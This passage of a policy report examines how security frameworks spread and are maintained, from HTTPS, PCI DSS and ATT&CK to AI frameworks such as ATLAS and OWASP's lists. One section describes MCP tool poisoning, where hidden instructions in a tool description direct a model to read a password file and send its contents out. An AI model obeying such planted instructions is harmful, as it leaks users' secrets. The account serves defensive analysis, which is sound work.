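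Browser makers meanwhile put pressure on websites to adopt HTTPS. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began labelling pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers over an unencrypted connection. In July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page, so customers of a shop without HTTPS saw a warning next to its address. According to Google, HTTPS accounted for roughly 30% to 45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015, depending on the operating system, and for 95% to 99% by about 2020. The share has changed little since.

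DNSSEC has been usable across the whole DNS since July 2010, when engineers signed its root. In *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (2017), Taejoong Chung and colleagues found that only about 1% of .com, .net and .org names used DNSSEC, and that 31% of those had failed to publish all the records needed to check their signatures. Today roughly one in twenty .com names is signed, and about a third of internet users rely on DNS services that check signatures.

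A site owner who signs a domain gets no visible reward. Browsers don't show visitors whether a site has DNSSEC, so nobody loses customers by leaving it out. Signing helps only visitors whose DNS service checks signatures, and a mistake can make the site unreachable for exactly those people. The messaging company Slack found this out in September 2021, when it tried to switch DNSSEC on and cut off some of its users for up to a day. HTTPS had also removed much of the need. An attacker who forges a DNS answer can send people to a fake bank, but without a valid certificate the browser will warn them. (This protection is incomplete, because certificate issuers use the DNS themselves when they check who controls a site. An attacker who fools the issuer's lookup can get a real certificate for the fake bank.)

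DNSSEC spread much more widely where somebody paid for it. The organisations that run the Dutch and Swedish country domains gave registrars, the companies that sell domain names, a discount for each name they signed. A registrar can sign thousands of names with one automated process, and more than half of .nl names are now signed. The US government instead ordered federal agencies in 2008 to sign their .gov domains by the end of 2009. Most eventually did, but other American organisations didn't follow. A mandate on one group pushes others past the adoption threshold only if they benefit from that group's adoption, and a business gains almost nothing when a government agency signs its own domain.

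Free certificates and browser warnings arrived within about two years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the rise of HTTPS. Both were probably necessary. Google could hardly have put a warning on millions of small sites if their owners had to pay to remove it, and free certificates alone would have given many owners no reason to switch. AI security has no single program like the browser, through which nearly every customer sees a product. Cloud platforms and coding assistants come closest, since they could apply a framework's measures by default for thousands of customers.

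Near-universal HTTPS has made it much harder to read or alter what people send over networks such as a café's Wi-Fi, but it hasn't stopped fraudulent websites. Fraudsters can get free certificates too, and by early 2021 more than four-fifths of phishing sites used HTTPS, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group.

### PCI DSS and the yearly audit

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) spread because contracts required it. Visa led the work on the first version in 2004, and since 2006 a council founded by five card companies has maintained it. The card companies hold banks responsible for their merchants' compliance, and a merchant that doesn't comply can lose the ability to take cards. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) cites an assessor who said that fines range from $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the merchant fixes the problem.

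This pressure worked quickly on large merchants. In December 2006 Visa announced fines for banks whose biggest merchants had not shown that they complied. Visa said that 77% of the largest US merchants had shown compliance by the end of 2007, up from about 12% in 2006.

Staying compliant was harder than passing an audit once. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, has published the share of organisations that still met every requirement when assessors checked them between yearly audits.

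| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |

The organisations in the sample change from year to year, which may explain some of the swings, but even in the best year nearly half failed.

The assessor told Stevens and colleagues that organisations often put off repairs until 30 to 40 days before an inspection, then assign one or two full-time staff to them. A company can pass an audit and still be vulnerable. Auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and it suffered a large data breach that November.

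In 2009 Visa's head of risk said that investigators had yet to find a breached company that was compliant at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because by Verizon's figures a large share of companies that had not been breached would have failed the same examination. To show that compliance protects merchants, Visa would have had to compare the breached companies with similar ones that had not been breached.

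### How ATT&CK spread without a mandate

Nobody has to use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems that MITRE opened to the public in 2015. In a 2020 survey by the University of California, Berkeley and the security company McAfee, 81% of organisations said they used it, though McAfee had an interest in the result because its products use ATT&CK. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

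ATT&CK spread mostly through vendors. Endpoint detection products watch laptops and servers for signs of an attack, mainly using rules that describe suspicious behaviour. Vendors label nearly every rule with the ATT&CK technique it is meant to catch, so an analyst who opens an alert sees an ATT&CK number without having chosen a framework.

In return, vendors gained a selling point. Virkud and colleagues found 19 vendors that had used ATT&CK in their advertising, 12 of them to promote their results in MITRE's evaluations. In these evaluations, MITRE's staff imitate the methods of a known group of attackers and record what each product detects. Twenty-one vendors took part in the round published in 2020 and 30 in the 2022 round, but only 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of the 2025 round. Voluntary participation can shrink quickly once companies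 decide it is no longer worth the effort. The labels have lasted better, probably because they take vendors much less effort than an evaluation.

### What an ATT&CK label tells a defender

In October 2022 Virkud and colleagues collected 2,251 labelled rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. Each product had at least one rule for 48% to 55% of the 191 techniques that ATT&CK then listed for attacks on company networks. Splunk and Elastic also publish a risk score for each rule, and their coverage fell to about a quarter when only high-risk rules were counted.

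The vendors may have left these gaps for reasons other than carelessness. All three products lacked rules for the same 53 techniques, and the researchers could suggest a reason for 51 of them. Some of these techniques happen where an endpoint product can't detect them, such as researching a company's staff on social media. For others, any rule would set off too many false alarms. Trying to cover all of ATT&CK would probably make a product worse.

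Vendors also often label the same threat differently, which makes the labels less useful as a common language. The researchers examined 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a criminal group, for which at least two products had rules. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one threat. Some disagreement is natural, because a criminal group may use many methods and each vendor may have written rules for different ones.

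That explanation doesn't fit every case. Elastic and Splunk have almost identical rules for suspicious uses of nslookup, a tool that queries the DNS. Elastic's label implies that an attacker is trying to control the machine, while Splunk's implies that the attacker is smuggling data out. Two analysts could look at the same event and reach different conclusions about what the intruder wanted.

A shared vocabulary produces a network effect only if people mean the same thing by its terms. If they don't, each new user adds less value than the simple model of adoption predicts. One member of MITRE's staff argued that varied labelling might be a good thing, and an experienced analyst can probably cope with it. This variation is a bigger problem for buyers who compare products by how many techniques they cover. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that some of its customers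 took 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean they were 90% secure.

Virkud and colleagues still consider ATT&CK useful for explaining alerts. They tested whether coverage is a good measure of security, and did not compare breaches at organisations that use ATT&CK with breaches at those that don't.

### Flaws in the standards themselves

A standard can also leave organisations exposed even if they follow it perfectly. Stevens and colleagues had six researchers examine three American standards line by line: PCI DSS, the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, and one of the security standards for the electricity grid. The researchers recorded every requirement that could make a fully compliant organisation vulnerable and discarded any they couldn't agree on. Four outside experts then judged a sample of the findings against their own experience.

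| Standard | Controls | Concerns found | Concerns put to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 concerns they saw, but 35 of those 36 were about the tax rules and PCI DSS. The expert on the grid standard said that other documents in its series cover some of what it leaves out. That may be right, but the expert had helped to write many of the standards in the series and may have been biased towards them. Either way, the study is much stronger evidence against the tax rules and PCI DSS than against the grid standard.

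Some of the requirements discouraged good security. PCI DSS applied certain extra checks only to companies that used wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a company could avoid the checks by using neither, though the researchers rated this a low risk. The tax rules made staff change their passwords at set intervals, which encourages people to write them down. The grid's regulator fines companies even for violations they report themselves. According to the grid expert, a company that takes extra precautions may therefore be fined for problems it would otherwise have missed.

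Flaws like these would matter less if auditors used judgement. NIST insists that nobody meant such programmes to serve as audit checklists, but all four experts had seen auditors go through a standard line by line. An imperfect checklist may still be better than none, but Stevens and colleagues did not measure how many breaches the rest of each standard prevents, because they assumed perfect compliance and looked for what could still go wrong.

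### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figures

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014, requires much less than PCI DSS. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, malware protection and software updates. For the basic level, an organisation fills in a questionnaire about its own security, and an outside body reviews the answers. A higher level, called Plus, adds independent testing. Both certificates last a year, and suppliers need one for some central government contracts.

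The number of Cyber Essentials certificates issued rose from fewer than 500 in January 2017 to just under 3,500 in January 2023, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*. Part of the growth came from organisations that had to get certified. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, surveyed 606 current and former users. The most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it. But the scheme has spread little beyond organisations with this kind of reason. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, out of more than 5 million eligible.

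The best-known evidence that the Cyber Essentials scheme works comes from insurance claims. According to a figure cited by Pye Tait Consulting, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. By the scheme's tenth anniversary, the figure had risen to 92%. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the 92% figure to the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. Based on this figure, the UK government said it "can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

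Claims figures alone can't prove that certification improves security, because organisations choose whether to get certified and those that do may already be more careful. Suppose that certification has no effect, and that every 100 careful organisations make 1 claim a year while every 100 careless ones make 10. If 90% of certified organisations are careful, compared with 10% of the rest, then every 100 certified organisations make 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 claims a year, and every 100 uncertified ones make 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1. The certified group therefore makes 79% fewer claims.

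Organisations probably don't sort themselves this neatly, so the scheme may well account for some of the gap. But there is good reason to think selection explains a lot of it, because scheme users told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very likely have put the controls in place without certification. Differences in size and industry could also contribute. Some of the bias may be in the opposite direction, since suppliers that must be certified because they handle personal data for the government may be more attractive targets than the average business.

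Much of the rest of the evaluation is opinion. Among users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But a comparison group of 516 organisations that had never been certified was about as confident in its own grasp of security, which the evaluators attributed to overconfidence. Only 8% of users had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risks, and 57% found this too difficult to judge.

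The survey included 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The group is small, but the result suggests that ISO 27001 certification should not be treated as proof of basic protection.

### Which controls go with fewer losses

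Pye Tait Consulting also cite research by Such and colleagues, in which the Cyber Essentials controls dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. Such and colleagues made up four company networks and checked 200 randomly chosen vulnerabilities against them. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 that could have affected the companies. Woods and Seymour explain in their review of security controls, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), that such a figure overstates the protection because it assumes that companies install updates promptly and gives every vulnerability the same weight. Attackers only ever exploit about 5% of vulnerabilities, and they choose those that give the best return for the effort.

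Woods and Seymour prefer evidence from real organisations, and found 18 such studies, eleven from industry and seven by academics. Across these, the most effective measure was reducing the attack surface, for example by closing network ports and switching off unneeded functions. Installing security updates quickly came second. The insurance broker Marsh compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their later claims and found large differences between controls.

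| Control | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening (secure settings, unneeded functions off) | 5.58 |
| Management of privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops and servers | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

The last row is surprising because a study of Microsoft accounts found that multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) cut the risk of compromise by 99%. Companies may apply it unevenly, and an attacker needs only one account without it. Marsh's clients may also face more skilled attackers than the average account holder. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has one. If they are right, a framework will achieve much less when people treat it as a checklist than when a team uses it and keeps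 checking its work.

They also argue that rules mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. They would rather governments fund services that make good practice easier, such as CVE and CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. The case for these services is good, but the argument against mandates goes further than the evidence. In one of the studies they review, a survey of firms in Israel, six easy measures were associated with a fall in the share of firms reporting an attack from 80% to 42%. A rule that got more firms to take those measures might do some good even if many carried them out badly.

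None of the 18 studies assigned controls at random, so most of them have the same weakness as the Cyber Essentials claims figures. An organisation's size can easily distort the results. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains each managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators together explained only another 3%.

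### What surveys show about AI frameworks

Surveys have begun to cover AI security, but seldom frameworks. For its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, the World Economic Forum, working with the consultancy Accenture, asked about 800 business and security leaders whether their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. Of these, 64% said yes, up from 37% a year earlier. However, the sample leans towards organisations with senior security staff, and Accenture sells security services. The "process" could also be anything from a thorough test against OWASP's list to a signed form.

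In 2024, the UK government published a survey of 350 British businesses that used AI or planned to use it. Nearly half had no security practices specific to AI.

No independent survey appears to have asked a representative sample of organisations which AI security frameworks they use and what for. Vendors' surveys are not a substitute, because the people who answer them are often customers or already interested in the product. The wording matters as much as the sample, since somebody who once read OWASP's list can truthfully select it when asked which frameworks "inform" their company's work. It would be better to ask when the company last changed a test, a detection rule or a contract because of a framework, and to request an example.

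Another way to judge a framework's usefulness is to check whether it covers the problems people have. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) examines the security issues that developers reported in AI projects and compares them with Cisco's taxonomy, OWASP's LLM list and AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities. The most common issue was incompatibility between software components when the program ran. Developers also often used pickle, a Python file format that can run an attacker's code when it is loaded. The researchers say that existing frameworks overlooked many such issues because those frameworks drew mainly on academic papers and white papers.

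This criticism is too harsh in the case of pickle, which OWASP's 2025 list does mention. A list of the worst risks also has good reason to leave out some common problems, because common problems are not always the dangerous ones. A stronger criticism is that some advice is hard to follow. OWASP recommends vetting data and models before use, but developers often can't inspect them well enough to do so.

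### A study that could link frameworks to incidents

No published study appears to link the use of an AI security framework to fewer or less harmful incidents. A simple comparison of companies that use ATLAS with companies that don't would have the same selection problem as the Cyber Essentials figures. It could also make ATLAS look harmful, because teams that use it probably keep better logs and so would record more of the attacks against them.

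A better study would recruit organisations that run similar systems, such as customer service chatbots, and offer a randomly chosen half of them free help to apply a framework. The other half would get the same help a year later. Researchers would compare all the organisations offered early help, including those that ignored the offer, with the rest, because organisations that follow through are likely to be more careful already.

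Such a study would have to be large, because serious incidents are probably rare. Suppose 5% of organisations have one each year and the framework halves this. Researchers would need about 900 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If only half of those offered help used it, the difference between the groups would shrink from 2.5 percentage points to 1.25, and each group would need about 4,200 organisations.

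Researchers could study far fewer organisations if they tested the chatbots directly. If testers broke into 60% of the chatbots in one group and 45% in the other, about 170 organisations in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The testers shouldn't know which group a chatbot belongs to. They should also use some attacks that the framework doesn't list, or the study might only show that organisations had prepared for the test. Common specifications for this kind of testing would let researchers compare results from different teams. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked such specifications second among the most cost-effective projects in AI security.

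An insurer would be well placed to run the study, because it already collects claims data and could include the free help in its policies. It would have to commit in advance to publishing the result, even if the framework made no difference. Woods and Seymour point out that companies rarely publish evidence that their own products don't work, and a steward or vendor that paid for a trial of its own framework would also be tempted to withhold an unfavourable result.

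## How fast frameworks are updated and who does the work

A framework can't help with an attack it doesn't yet cover, and AI systems gain new features, with new weaknesses, every few months. Supporters of volunteer communities and consortia say these groups can add an attack soon after it appears because they need nobody's permission. Supporters of formal standards reply that auditors, trainers and buyers need a text that stays the same long enough to use. Publication dates can partly test the claim about speed.

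### When frameworks covered two attacks

Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter and Simon Willison gave the attack its name.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released on 25 November 2024, is a common way to connect an AI application to outside tools and data. A company that wants its assistant to send email can connect it to an MCP server, a program that offers the model tools and describes each one in plain language. The model uses these descriptions to select a tool, so an attacker who controls a server can hide instructions in them, such as an order to read a password file and include its contents in the next request. The user may never see the description. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack in April 2025 and called it tool poisoning. The program behind a tool can also be malicious.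 In September 2025, the security company Koi reported an MCP server that sent users' emails as asked but secretly copied each one to an outside address.

The table counts months from 12 September 2022 for prompt injection and from 1 April 2025 for tool poisoning.

| Framework | Prompt injection | Lag in months | MCP tool poisoning | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP lists | 1 August 2023 | 11 | 10 December 2025 | 8 |
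| ATLAS | 25 October 2023 | 13 | 30 March 2026 | 12 |
| NIST's taxonomy | 4 January 2024 | 16 | No final edition yet | 20 or more |
| CoSAI guidance | By July 2025 | 34 | 27 January 2026 | 10 |
| Formal standard | December 2025 (ETSI) | 39 | Apparently none | 20 or more |

The ATLAS dates are the creation dates in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file. On 6 November 2023, MITRE (2023) announced the update that included prompt injection. Each lag in the last column would be about four months longer if counted from the release of MCP instead of the first report of tool poisoning.

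Formal standards came last for both indirect prompt injection and tool poisoning. ETSI named indirect prompt injection in a technical specification eight months before the full European Standard, and ISO/IEC 27090 followed in October 2026, 49 months after the attack became public. NIST's 2025 edition came out about a week before Invariant Labs' report on tool poisoning, too early to cover it. NIST's draft on attacks against agents appeared in November 2026.

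CoSAI's MCP paper is a fairer test of its speed than its long lag on prompt injection, since the coalition only began in July 2024. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), the paper sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories, including identity, input checking and the supply chain. It separates familiar security problems that AI makes worse from those that arise only when a model uses tools. CoSAI finished two months after OWASP's volunteers, even though Anthropic, which developed the protocol, is a member. The paper covers far more than an entry in a top ten, which may account for the delay.

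OWASP was first both times, by starting new lists rather than updating old ones. Its 2025 list for LLM applications came out a week before Anthropic released MCP, and the next edition did not appear until August 2026. Tool poisoning got into an OWASP list in December 2025 because volunteers had written a separate list for agentic applications. A community can move quickly when a new subject attracts people, but that doesn't mean it can revise an existing document quickly.

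Two cases can't establish how fast each kind of steward usually is. Both attacks were famous, and less prominent ones may be added later or not at all. The gaps between OWASP, ATLAS and CoSAI on tool poisoning are small enough to be due to chance. ATLAS may also have been quicker than the table shows, because a technique that MITRE later withdrew seems to have covered poisoned tools from late January 2026, and a case study could have described one earlier. The dates also don't show how useful each entry was, since ETSI's mention of prompt injection counts the same as a full page of advice would.

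### Release schedules

| Framework | Release record | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 18 months with updates from June 2021 to October 2025; monthly since spring 2026 | About 3 months, then 1 |
| ATT&CK | Every April and October since 2021 | 6 months |
| OWASP list for LLM applications | August 2023, November 2024, August 2026 | 15 months, then 21 |
| NIST's taxonomy | January 2024, March 2025; draft in November 2026 | 14 months, then 20 to the draft |
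| CoSAI guidance | Six main publications, September 2025 to May 2026 | No revised editions among them |

The ATLAS figure comes from an unofficial copy of MITRE's updates page. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open source projects, counted 29 tagged versions of the ATLAS data between December 2021 and March 2026. That count is higher, probably because MITRE also tags small corrections.

Moving from quarterly to monthly releases saves only about a month, because an entry that is ready at a random moment waits, on average, half the time between releases. ATLAS took a year or more to cover each attack. MITRE released four ATLAS updates without prompt injection, in October 2022 and in January, February and April 2023, before adding it. In September 2025, five months after Invariant Labs' report on poisoned tools, MITRE added fifteen techniques and sub-techniques, mostly about agents, but none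 for poisoned tools. Most of the delay must therefore have come before the entries were ready to publish, while MITRE was learning of the attacks, deciding whether they belonged and writing them up.

CoSAI's record doesn't yet show how well it maintains its work, because publishing new documents is different from revising existing ones. CoSAI has announced a second version of the MCP guidance, which will be a better test of how well it does this.

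### Who makes the changes

ATLAS, the OWASP GenAI project and CoSAI keep much of their work in public repositories, so somebody could count the active contributors and calculate the share of changes made by the busiest few. No such analysis appears to have been published for any of the three. The figures that are easy to find are poor substitutes. The ATLAS data had 26 forks in March 2026, and MITRE's GitHub page for ATLAS lists no public members. At CoSAI, the workstream that wrote the MCP paper has 40 forks and the one on risk governance has 5. Many people who fork a repository never propose a change, and those who can edit the original don't need a fork. Only about a quarter of the experts who joined the work on OWASP's first LLM list were active, which gives a rough idea of the usual pattern.

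A few developers usually do most of the work on a software project. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Guilherme Avelino and colleagues estimated the "truck factor" of 133 popular GitHub projects, which is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble. It was one or two for 65% of the projects. When they asked developers about the estimates, only about half of the valid answers agreed even partly, so the figure is approximate.

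A similar count for a threat catalogue could mislead, because the person who enters a change may not have written it. Suppose a MITRE employee enters 60 of 100 changes to ATLAS, and 45 of those 60 came from outside companies. The repository would record the employee as making 60% of the changes, though they wrote only 15%. The 15% shows that the catalogue draws on many people's knowledge, but 60% of the work of entering changes would stop if the employee left.

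Having a few people do most of the writing can be harmless or even helpful, since one editor keeps definitions consistent. Relying on a few reviewers is riskier, because a single tired or dishonest reviewer can let bad changes through, as the xz backdoor showed. A steward could publish how many people can approve changes and how many did so in the past year.

### curl and the flood of AI-written reports

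Reviewers now also have to handle submissions that AI tools write in minutes. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019, the project paid people who reported real security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning plausible text about flaws that didn't exist. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between half an hour and several hours.

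In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (January 2026), Stenberg wrote that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. The bounty had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, but curl ended it on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for careless reports.

With three people spending half an hour each, a report takes the team at least 1.5 hours of work. If 15% of reports are real, that comes to 10 hours for each vulnerability found. If 5% are real, it comes to 30 hours.

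The team measured the fall in the confirmation rate by investigating the reports and recording the results. The 20% figure is Stenberg's judgement, since nobody can reliably tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. AI is probably not the only cause of the fall, because the flaws left in curl after six years of bounties may have been harder to find.

Threat catalogues pay no bounties, so people have less reason to submit junk, though some might still do it for public credit. No steward appears to have published how many AI-written proposals it receives. A bad proposal may also be harder to reject than a false report about curl. A developer can test a reported flaw by running curl, but an ATLAS reviewer may have no way to check a reported attack on an unnamed bank. The ATLAS website automatically checks the format of uploaded case studies, according to the project documentation that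 Ecosyste.ms copied, but a format check can't detect an invented incident.

### When AI tools help maintainers

curl has also benefited from AI. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a long list of possible bugs that he had found with AI-assisted tools. It led to about 50 fixes, most of them for minor bugs, and Stenberg praised the findings. Rogers understood the tools and had sorted their results before sending them, which spared curl's team some of the work.

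OpenSSL's January 2026 security release fixed twelve flaws, and the security company AISLE says its AI system found all of them. OpenSSL confirmed that the flaws were real and credited AISLE's researchers. The account of how much the system did without their help comes from AISLE, which sells the technology.

Firmer evidence comes from a competition that ended in August 2025, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organisers planted flaws in real open source software, so they knew the right answers. The finalists' automated systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Maintainers can handle a report much more easily when it comes with a working fix, though they still have to check the fix.

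Even good security reports take time to handle. OpenSSL's team already receives far more of them than it used to, and the project doesn't gain more people to fix flaws when more real ones are found.

None of these results is about maintaining a threat catalogue. MITRE is building an ATLAS Agent that answers questions about its catalogue, but has apparently not published any measure of whether the agent saves reviewers' time. AI tools could probably find duplicate entries and compare a proposal with its sources. The output of both tasks is easier to check than a new claim about an attack.

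### What fast updates cost

Every release creates work for users. If a security team spends four hours on each new version of a catalogue, reading the changes, testing the import into its tools and correcting its training slides, two releases a year take eight hours and twelve take 48. Relabelling detection rules takes additional time. A large bank will hardly notice the extra work, but a hospital with two security staff may stop updating.

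Quick releases can also let mistakes through. In the July 2026 edition of ATLAS, the entry on using stolen web session cookies (small files that keep a user logged in) has a link labelled "Steal Web Session Cookie". It leads to AML.T0103, the entry on deploying AI agents, instead of AML.T0113. MITRE had added the cookie entries only a month earlier. Two other techniques, one for stealing credentials and one for avoiding defences, are listed with the same ATT&CK number, though ATT&CK has a separate number for each. A simple script could flag both kinds of error.

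MITRE's ATLAS catalogue wrongly grades deepfake-assisted phishing as "feasible", which means the attack has been shown only in research. The entry itself cites reports of real frauds, including one that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE may base the grade only on its own case studies. A team that filters the catalogue for attacks that criminals already use would miss one of the most expensive of them.

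Related frameworks can also become inconsistent with each other, even when MITRE maintains all of them. MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026. One half, now called Stealth, kept the number TA0005, and the other, Defense Impairment, got the new number TA0112, according to SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software. Three months later, ATLAS still listed Defense Evasion as the equivalent of TA0005. D3FEND, MITRE's site on defences, shows an older wording of the ATLAS definition of indirect prompt injection.

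### Versions, stable numbers and retired entries

Version numbers let users choose when to switch to a new release. MITRE's *Version History* says that new ATT&CK content raises the first part of the number, as from 18 to 19, while typo and data corrections raise only the second, as from 18.0 to 18.1. MITRE also keeps old versions of the website, so when a report cites "ATT&CK 18.1", readers can look up what the labels meant at the time. Major releases come every April and October, so teams can plan their training around them.

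The data format needs its own version number, because a program may fail if MITRE reorganises the file, even if every definition stays the same. ATLAS now has both a content version (2026.07) and a format version (6.0.0). MITRE's *archived changelog* describes a similar field in ATT&CK that lets software check whether it can read the data.

A stable identifier keeps old records easy to find when a technique's name changes. In September 2025 MITRE renamed the ATLAS technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" because the industry had largely stopped talking about plugins. The identifier stayed AML.T0053, so searching for it still returned incidents that analysts had labelled under the old name.

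This works only if the number keeps roughly the same meaning, and the meaning of TA0005 changed. A report from 2025 might use it for an attacker who switched off a bank's monitoring software, which now belongs under TA0112. A computer that applies the new definition to the old label will count the attack as stealth, and nothing will alert the analyst to the mistake. MITRE could have avoided this by retiring TA0005 and giving both new tactics new numbers, but then every rule that used TA0005 would have needed a new label.

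ATT&CK keeps deprecated, or retired, entries with a notice, and can also mark an entry as "revoked" and point to its replacement. ATLAS has handled at least one change less clearly. In July 2026 MITRE grouped the publication of poisoned datasets, models and agent tools under a new technique, AML.T0115. Poisoned datasets and models previously had their own numbers, AML.T0019 and AML.T0058, but the new file no longer connects either to a tactic. AML.T0104, which seems to have covered poisoned tools, is missing. A company whose incident records use these numbers has to work out the replacements from MITRE's release notes or the new entries.

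The new entries' creation dates also make the poisoning of published datasets look like a July 2026 addition, although ATLAS had already covered it for years. A field listing each entry's earlier numbers would fix both problems.

A steward can offer both speed and stability by publishing frequent updates alongside a fixed edition. MITRE could keep publishing ATLAS every month for analysts who track new attacks, and name one release a year as the edition for contracts, courses and audits. That edition would receive corrections but no new content. The ATT&CK Sync project at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense already helps organisations bring new versions of ATT&CK into their own systems. A yearly ATLAS edition would still be far more current than a formal standard that takes four years to write, and a hospital with two security staff could keep up with it.

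## One framework, or many that are mapped to each other

MITRE has trouble keeping its own catalogues consistent, and a security team may have to work with documents from several stewards. Some people think there are too many frameworks and stewards should merge them or at least agree on common terms. Others think agreeing early would lock in mistakes, and people with different jobs need different documents.

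The complaint about overlap comes mostly from people who train and advise defenders. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) quotes Rob T. Lee, head of research at SANS, which trains security staff, as saying that students who ask which AI security framework to follow "get different answers from their respected sources". A hospital with two security staff, for example, can't spend a week reconciling three guides to prompt injection. OWASP's *MOSAIC*, the project page of a group formed in response to this problem, warns that some teams combine incompatible approaches or stop following guidance at all.

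Overlap between frameworks also takes up experts' time. Few people can judge whether a reported attack on an AI agent is real, and each framework that covers the attack needs their help. OWASP and CoSAI published advice on tool poisoning within two months of each other. By then OWASP had joined CoSAI's technical steering committee, which CoSAI (2025) said would keep different organisations' work aligned.

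In the earlier example of 100 organisations, each is 2.95 better off when all of them use one framework. If they split evenly between two frameworks that do the same job, each can share labels with only 49 others. Each then gains 1 + 0.05 × 49 = 3.45, which leaves 0.45 after subtracting the cost of 3. If they split three ways, each gains about 2.6, which is less than the cost, so each would do better with no framework.

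This is a good theoretical argument, but there is little evidence of harm. SANS claims that the harm from fragmentation "shows up as real incidents", and cites its own survey, in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps. These figures are about skills, which SANS sells courses in, and don't show that disagreement between guides caused any breach. No published study appears to have tested whether it does.

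A group that sets out to reduce fragmentation can add to it. In its 2024 charter, CoSAI called securing AI "a fragmented endeavor" and blamed a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines. CoSAI has since published at least six documents of its own.

The best argument for keeping several frameworks is that nobody yet knows which categories are right. If every steward had adopted NIST's old definition of direct prompt injection, which included jailbreaking, correcting it would have meant relabelling everyone's incident records. A common vocabulary from 2023 would also have featured plugins prominently, a word the industry soon dropped. Having separate stewards also means that one can describe a new attack while another is still catching up. OWASP's volunteers described tool poisoning almost four months before MITRE added it to ATLAS, and users of a single framework run by the slower steward would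 have had to wait.

The other reason to have several frameworks is that their readers do different jobs. A developer about to release a chatbot can work through a list of ten risks, but probably not a list of more than a hundred attack techniques. An analyst investigating a leak needs the longer list, and an auditor needs requirements that a company can pass or fail. A single document for all three would be long, and each reader would have to skip most of it.

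### How well ATLAS and OWASP's list match

Overlap between two frameworks is wasteful only if the same reader gets the same information from both. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compares the two best-known frameworks, ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, by sorting 52 ATLAS case studies into OWASP's ten risks. The study uses directed content analysis, in which researchers choose the categories before reading the cases.

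They found "substantial but uneven alignment", with three kinds of gap:

- Some OWASP categories rarely appear in the ATLAS cases.
- Some weaknesses are specific to one modality, meaning the kind of data a system handles, such as text or images.
- Attackers prepare in ways that OWASP's list doesn't capture.

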